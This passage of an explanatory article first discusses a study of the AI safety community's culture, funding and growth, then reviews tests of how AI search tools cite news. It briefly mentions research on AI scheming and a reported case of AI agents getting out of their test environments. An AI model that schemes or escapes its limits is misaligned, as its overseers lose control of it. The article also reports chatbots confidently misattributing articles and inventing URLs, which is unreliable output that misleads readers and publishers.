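The article also contains evidence against a monoculture. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the enthusiasm for one kind of interpretability "misguided" and blamed it on the leaders of Anthropic and the grant-makers around them. A group of researchers warned that studies of scheming by AI systems could repeat the errors of ape language research fifty years ago, when scientists who wanted to find language in apes wrongly believed they had. The group takes the risk of scheming seriously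 and wants better evidence for it.

### Does it matter where a belief came from?

The obvious objection to the project is that explaining how a belief spread doesn't refute it. People may have learned about AI risk from a student reading group and still be right. The five authors don't claim otherwise, but they say that understanding the community's culture is "crucial to evaluating" its claims.

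An author's friends and funders matter a great deal when the evidence for a claim is that many well-informed people agree with it, but hardly at all when the evidence is an experiment that another laboratory can rerun.

Suppose you think there is a 10 per cent chance that some danger is real, and that any one expert is three times as likely to raise the alarm if the danger is real as if it isn't. If five experts work on the question separately and all raise the alarm, you should be about 96 per cent sure the danger is real. But if one of them did the work and the other four repeated the conclusion, you should be only 25 per cent sure. Learning about the copying removes most of your reason for alarm, but it can't take you below the 10 per cent you started with, because copying isn't evidence that the danger is unreal.

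Actual communities fall somewhere between these cases. The study gives good reason to think that members' opinions are not independent, since they read the same books and post on the same forums, but it doesn't measure how much each member worked out alone. Critics in AI ethics also share conferences and reading lists, so their agreement that the risks are speculative is likewise weaker evidence than the number of people who agree would suggest.

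Knowing the culture also helps people separate its moral convictions from its knowledge claims, which the authors say it fuses. The statement "AI is the most important problem in the world", for example, combines an estimate of how likely a disaster is with a judgement about how much people who don't yet exist should count. Someone who knows where the statement comes from can accept one without the other.

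### How far the portrait still fits

The study's account of the field dates from 2022 and 2023, and the field has grown a lot since. Silva and Oduro count 160 safety papers in 2023 at the ten conferences they examined and 1,282 in 2025, when safety overtook ethics. According to Transformer, applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. Reading groups and career advice probably can't account for an eightfold rise in papers over two years. The student in the study's opening example found the community before the research, but many people now must be finding the research first, and some may never find the community.

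The field's sources of funding have also changed. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a data analysis posted on LessWrong, finds that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, as national institutes in several countries opened or expanded. It also counts about $268 million of venture capital in safety start-ups, whose investors expect a return. These changes make it harder to describe AI safety as a field supported by a few effective altruist donors.

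Governments may now spend more in total, but non-profits, including those that train newcomers, still depend on a small circle of donors. Transformer reports that US federal agencies have little interest in alignment research, so most organisations turn to donors with ties to effective altruism. Coefficient Giving alone had put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024.

*A genealogy of AI safety* also suggests that grants alone don't explain what researchers study. Interpretability, one of the field's largest subjects, received only about $1 million in grants but about 37 times as much scientific attention as that sum would predict. Companies may have paid for much of this work through salaries, which don't show up as grants. Even so, a study of grant-makers alone would have missed the subject.

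The community's politics have also moved away from the mainly technical remedy that the study described. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They didn't call for a halt, and signing the letter doesn't show that someone belongs to the AI safety community. But the letter fits the study's prediction that people with these concerns would keep influencing the debate from inside the industry, and engineers can't carry out its proposal by themselves.

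Ahmed's description of the community's scenarios as speculative is less accurate now than when it was written. Reuters reported in December 2026 that AI companies had disclosed cases of AI agents getting out of their test environments, so systems that act outside the limits their makers set are no longer hypothetical. Human extinction is still hypothetical, and people disagree about how likely such systems are to cause it.

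## Tests of how AI search tools cite news

Jaźwińska's tests at the Tow Center deal with which outlet published a story and where to read it. Anyone can check these facts, whereas the AI safety study dealt with claims about the future, which outsiders find hard to check.

A traditional search engine returns a list of links, so people who want to know more have to visit one of the sites. An AI search tool, a chatbot that searches the live web and answers in its own words, often tells them enough that they don't. The publisher that paid for the reporting then loses the visit and the advertising income from it. It can still get a citation, which names it as the source and links to the full story. Without a citation, readers have no easy way to check that the tool has summarised the story correctly.

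*One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (Ponsford, 2026) takes its figure from a survey by Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator. But only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, according to *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026). So most users won't notice a wrong citation, and may blame the publisher for a mistake it didn't make.

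### ChatGPT search, November 2024

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT search, it claimed it had "collaborated extensively with the news industry". The Tow Center tested the product and published the results in Columbia Journalism Review on 27 November 2024 as *How ChatGPT Search (Mis)represents Publisher Content*. Its researchers took quotes from ten articles by each of 20 publishers and asked ChatGPT to identify each quote's source. They used only quotes for which Google or Bing returned the original article in the top three results.

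ChatGPT gave a wrong or partly wrong answer for 153 of the 200 quotes. It indicated doubt or said that it couldn't find the article only seven times.

Some errors were to be expected, since 40 of the quotes came from publishers that had blocked OpenAI's search crawler, the program that collects web pages for the tool. But even if ChatGPT got all 40 wrong, it still got 113 of the other 160 wrong, or about 71 per cent.

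In one case, ChatGPT attributed a reader's letter in the Orlando Sentinel to Time magazine. For a quote from a New York Times feature about an endangered whale species, it cited a website that had plagiarised the whole article. Its answers also changed between attempts. It first credited a Washington Post story to the New York Times, but gave the right newspaper, date and link when the researchers repeated the question.

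An OpenAI spokesperson complained that the Tow Center had withheld its data and methodology, and called the study "an atypical test of our product". The Tow Center replied that it had described its methods to OpenAI but hadn't shared the data before publication. It released the data with the article, though this didn't address whether the test was atypical.

### Eight tools, March 2025

Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar ran a larger test in February 2025 to see whether other companies' products had the same problem. Columbia Journalism Review published the results on 6 March as *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. The test covered ChatGPT Search, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, DeepSeek Search, the free and paid versions of Perplexity, and two versions of xAI's Grok.

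They chose 20 publishers with different attitudes to AI companies, including some with licensing deals and some with lawsuits. They picked ten articles at random from each publisher and selected an excerpt from each by hand, again using only text for which Google returned the original article in the first three results. They then gave all 200 excerpts to each of the eight tools, for a total of 1,600 queries, and asked each time for the article's headline, publisher, publication date and web address.

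The researchers graded the answers by hand on whether the tool had found the right article, publisher and web address. An answer with all three right was "correct". If some were right and the rest missing, it was "correct but incomplete", and if some were right and others wrong, it was "partially incorrect". An answer with nothing right was "completely incorrect". They used separate labels for answers that gave no information and for publishers that blocked the tool's crawler. Unlike the November test, this one didn't grade the date, so the two sets of scores aren't strictly comparable.

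ChatGPT recognised only one of the ten excerpts from the San Francisco Chronicle, one of the 20 publishers. It named the newspaper but gave no web address, which is "correct but incomplete" under the grading rules. Adding an invented address would have made the answer "partially incorrect", and offering another newspaper's story with a link to that story would have made it "completely incorrect".

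Overall, the tools answered more than 60 per cent of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity did best, getting 37 per cent wrong, and Grok 3 did worst, getting 94 per cent wrong. Grok 3's error rate was probably so high largely because of bad links. Of its 200 citations, 154 led to error pages, and it often made up the address of an article it had correctly identified. A reader given the right headline and publisher could still have found the story with an ordinary search. More than half of Gemini's answers also had broken or invented links, and only one of its answers was completely correct.

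Most of the tools rarely hedged or declined to answer. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles, but it used cautious wording in only 15 of its 200 answers and never declined to answer. Copilot was the exception and declined more questions than it answered.

The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok gave more correct answers than the free ones, but also more incorrect answers, because they declined to answer less often. In a hypothetical test of 200 questions, a free tool might get 80 right and 60 wrong and decline 60, while a paid tool gets 95 right and 90 wrong and declines 15. An answer from the paid tool is then more likely to be wrong (49 per cent against 43), though people who pay for a better product probably expect its answers to be more reliable.

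The tools also cited copies of articles instead of the originals. Perplexity had a partnership with the Texas Tribune, yet its paid version cited syndicated copies for three of the ten Tribune excerpts. USA Today blocked ChatGPT's crawler, and ChatGPT cited a copy of one of its articles on Yahoo News. Readers who follow these citations find the right text, but on another site instead of the original publisher's.

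### Blocked crawlers and licensing deals

Publishers use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which parts of a site to stay out of. The file has no legal force, and it works only if the company that runs the crawler chooses to follow it. The publisher also has to know the crawler's name, and the makers of DeepSeek and Grok hadn't made their crawlers' names public.

Perplexity's paid version correctly identified nearly a third of the 90 excerpts from publishers that had blocked it. The free version identified all ten excerpts from National Geographic, which had blocked Perplexity's crawler and kept the articles behind a paywall. Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar concluded that Perplexity may have ignored the publisher's wishes, though they noted that a tool can also learn about an article from other sites that quote it. Their test can't distinguish between these explanations, because they could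 see only the answers and the robots.txt files. Perplexity didn't respond to their request for comment.

Microsoft uses the same crawler for Copilot and its search engine Bing, so a publisher that blocks it disappears from both. None of the 20 publishers had blocked it.

Licensing deals, which often give an AI company direct access to a publisher's articles, didn't reliably help either. *Time* had deals with both OpenAI and Perplexity and was among the publishers the tools identified most accurately. But the Chronicle, whose owner, Hearst, also had a deal with OpenAI, had only one excerpt recognised. Ten articles per publisher are too few to measure a modest benefit, since a tool that recognises half of a newspaper's articles in the long run could easily score from two to eight out of ten. The result does show that a deal doesn't guarantee correct citation. *Time*'s chief operating officer,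 Mark Howard, said the companies intended to be accurate but hadn't promised to be right every time.

Only two of the companies whose tools they tested, OpenAI and Microsoft, replied, and neither addressed the specific findings. OpenAI sent almost the same statement as in November. It said it supports publishers through "summaries, quotes, clear links, and attribution" and had worked with partners to improve citations. Microsoft said it respects robots.txt and honours the instructions of websites that don't want its generative AI models to use their content.

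### Limits of the design

OpenAI reasonably called the first test atypical. Few people paste a paragraph into a chatbot to find its source. More often they ask about events, such as an election, and a tool that is bad at tracing excerpts might still answer well and link to a suitable article. Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar accept that their test may not reflect typical use, but defend it as a task that a traditional search engine does easily. They say they expected the tools to indicate when they couldn't do it.

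The comparison with Google is limited because the researchers kept only excerpts that Google could trace, which guaranteed it a perfect score. The results show that the AI search tools failed at something an older tool could do, but not how often Google would fail on excerpts selected without using Google.

They also ran each query only once, and they warn that running it again would probably produce different answers. This variation affects individual examples more than totals based on 1,600 queries. The companies have since replaced the models behind these tools, so the percentages apply to the early 2025 versions.

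### Later measurements

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran a test closer to ordinary use. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU 2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, with missing, misleading or incorrect attributions in 31 per cent of answers. Major accuracy problems appeared in 20 per cent.

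These figures are lower than the Tow Center's 60 per cent, but the journalists judged whole answers to news questions, while the Tow Center checked whether a tool could name a particular article, so the difference doesn't show how much the tools improved. Gemini raised the average, with significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers. If the four assistants answered roughly equal numbers of questions, the other three averaged about 35 per cent.

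The BBC had done a similar study earlier in 2025. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51 to 37 per cent between the two studies, according to the full report by the EBU and BBC.

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots in February 2026 on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC News stories, in six languages. The average score was 88.1 per cent. Grok 4 scored 95 per cent, a year after Grok 3 had failed 94 per cent of the Tow Center's queries. Grok may well have improved a lot, but the two tests don't measure by how much, because picking a fact from five options is far easier than finding an article and giving its URL. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the options on a later day's questions, the average fell from about 87 to about 70 per cent.

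More than 70 per cent of the errors came from the search step, where the chatbot found nothing useful or found a different source with different details. Scores were lowest for Hindi, at 79 per cent, and the chatbots answering Hindi questions cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. The chatbots did much worse when a question contained a small false assumption, such as a person might make when half-remembering a story. The most easily misled model accepted the false assumption 64 per cent of the time.

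Although every question came from a BBC story, Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited the BBC. GPT-5 gave at least one link in almost every answer but cited the BBC in only 0.2 per cent of them. Suzgun and colleagues think this is partly because the BBC blocks AI crawlers and some companies respect the block. The chatbots could usually find the same facts elsewhere, so a publisher that successfully blocks crawlers may lose the credit without keeping the information to itself.

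Results vary with the task. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and repeated them less often than search engines did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. None of these later projects gave the tools an excerpt to trace, so their results don't show how current tools would do on the Tow Center's task.

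A tool can also get news wrong by not searching the web. Hours after the United States captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, *Wired* asked ChatGPT about it and got the answer that it hadn't happened. In Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026), Chandrasekar and Jaźwińska report that they asked the same question on 5 January, two days after the attack, and got the right answer from a web search. They argue that the first answer was wrong because the system hadn't searched, and call this a product defect. Their explanation is plausible, but there was also far more coverage to find by 5 January.

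### Readers, agents and deals in 2026

In other articles from 2026, Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar examine why people keep using these tools and what publishers can do about it. *AI Versus Accuracy?* (Columbia Journalism Review, February 2026) discusses two interview studies, with 20 and 53 participants. All 20 people in the smaller study preferred AI to going directly to a news publisher, even though they knew the answers weren't perfect. They found it quicker, and it let them avoid adverts and paywalls. Many still went to established outlets for important stories. The samples are too small to represent news readers in general, as the article points out.

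Some of the 20 participants looked for names such as CNN in the citations and took them as a sign of quality, often without clicking. Nick Hagar, one of the researchers, said that participants called this "a transitive property", meaning that if they trusted CNN, they could trust an answer that cited it. This reasoning holds only if the tool took the answer from CNN and reported it correctly, and the Tow Center's tests give good reason not to assume that.

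The May article in Columbia Journalism Review, *AI Agents Are Coming for News. Can Publishers Reclaim Control?*, is about software that collects news on a person's behalf. ChatGPT Pulse, for example, writes a personal briefing using information such as the user's calendar and emails. If all of a publisher's readers used such agents, the publisher would mostly be serving bots and wouldn't know who was reading its work.

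The article describes three tools that might help. The Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI systems to outside data, would let publishers control who gets their articles and in what format. A Skill.md file can contain instructions for an agent to attribute quotes clearly or include citations. Really Simple Licensing lets publishers state what AI companies may do with their work and what they must pay. But all three, like robots.txt, depend on AI companies agreeing to use them. Wikipedia offered a paid data service for years while AI companies took its pages for free, and it began to get licensing agreements only after it complained in public. Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar conclude that real change will need regulation and enforcement.

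Publishers have been suing AI companies, signing deals with them, or both. The New York Times sued OpenAI and licensed its work to Amazon, reportedly for $20 million to $25 million a year. Jaźwińska introduced a public tracker of lawsuits, deals and grants in *Lawsuit or License?* (Columbia Journalism Review, December 2025). The tracker relies on publicly available information, so it can't include agreements that both sides keep secret.

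Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar presented an updated version of the tracker on 29 October 2026 in *Columbia Journalism Review*'s "Who Wins, Who Sues, Who Pays the Price", with new charts of the connections between publishers and AI companies. That month, the owner of USA Today sued OpenAI for more than $250 million, a group of Canadian news organisations sued Anthropic, and Google expanded a licensing programme through deals with more than 400 publications. The OpenAI Foundation also gave grants to 29 journalism organisations. The article points to "striking geographic inequities" overall. Most news publishers can't afford a lawsuit or a formal deal, as Jaźwińska wrote when the tracker was launched, but what the larger ones win or accept is likely to affect what everyone else gets paid.
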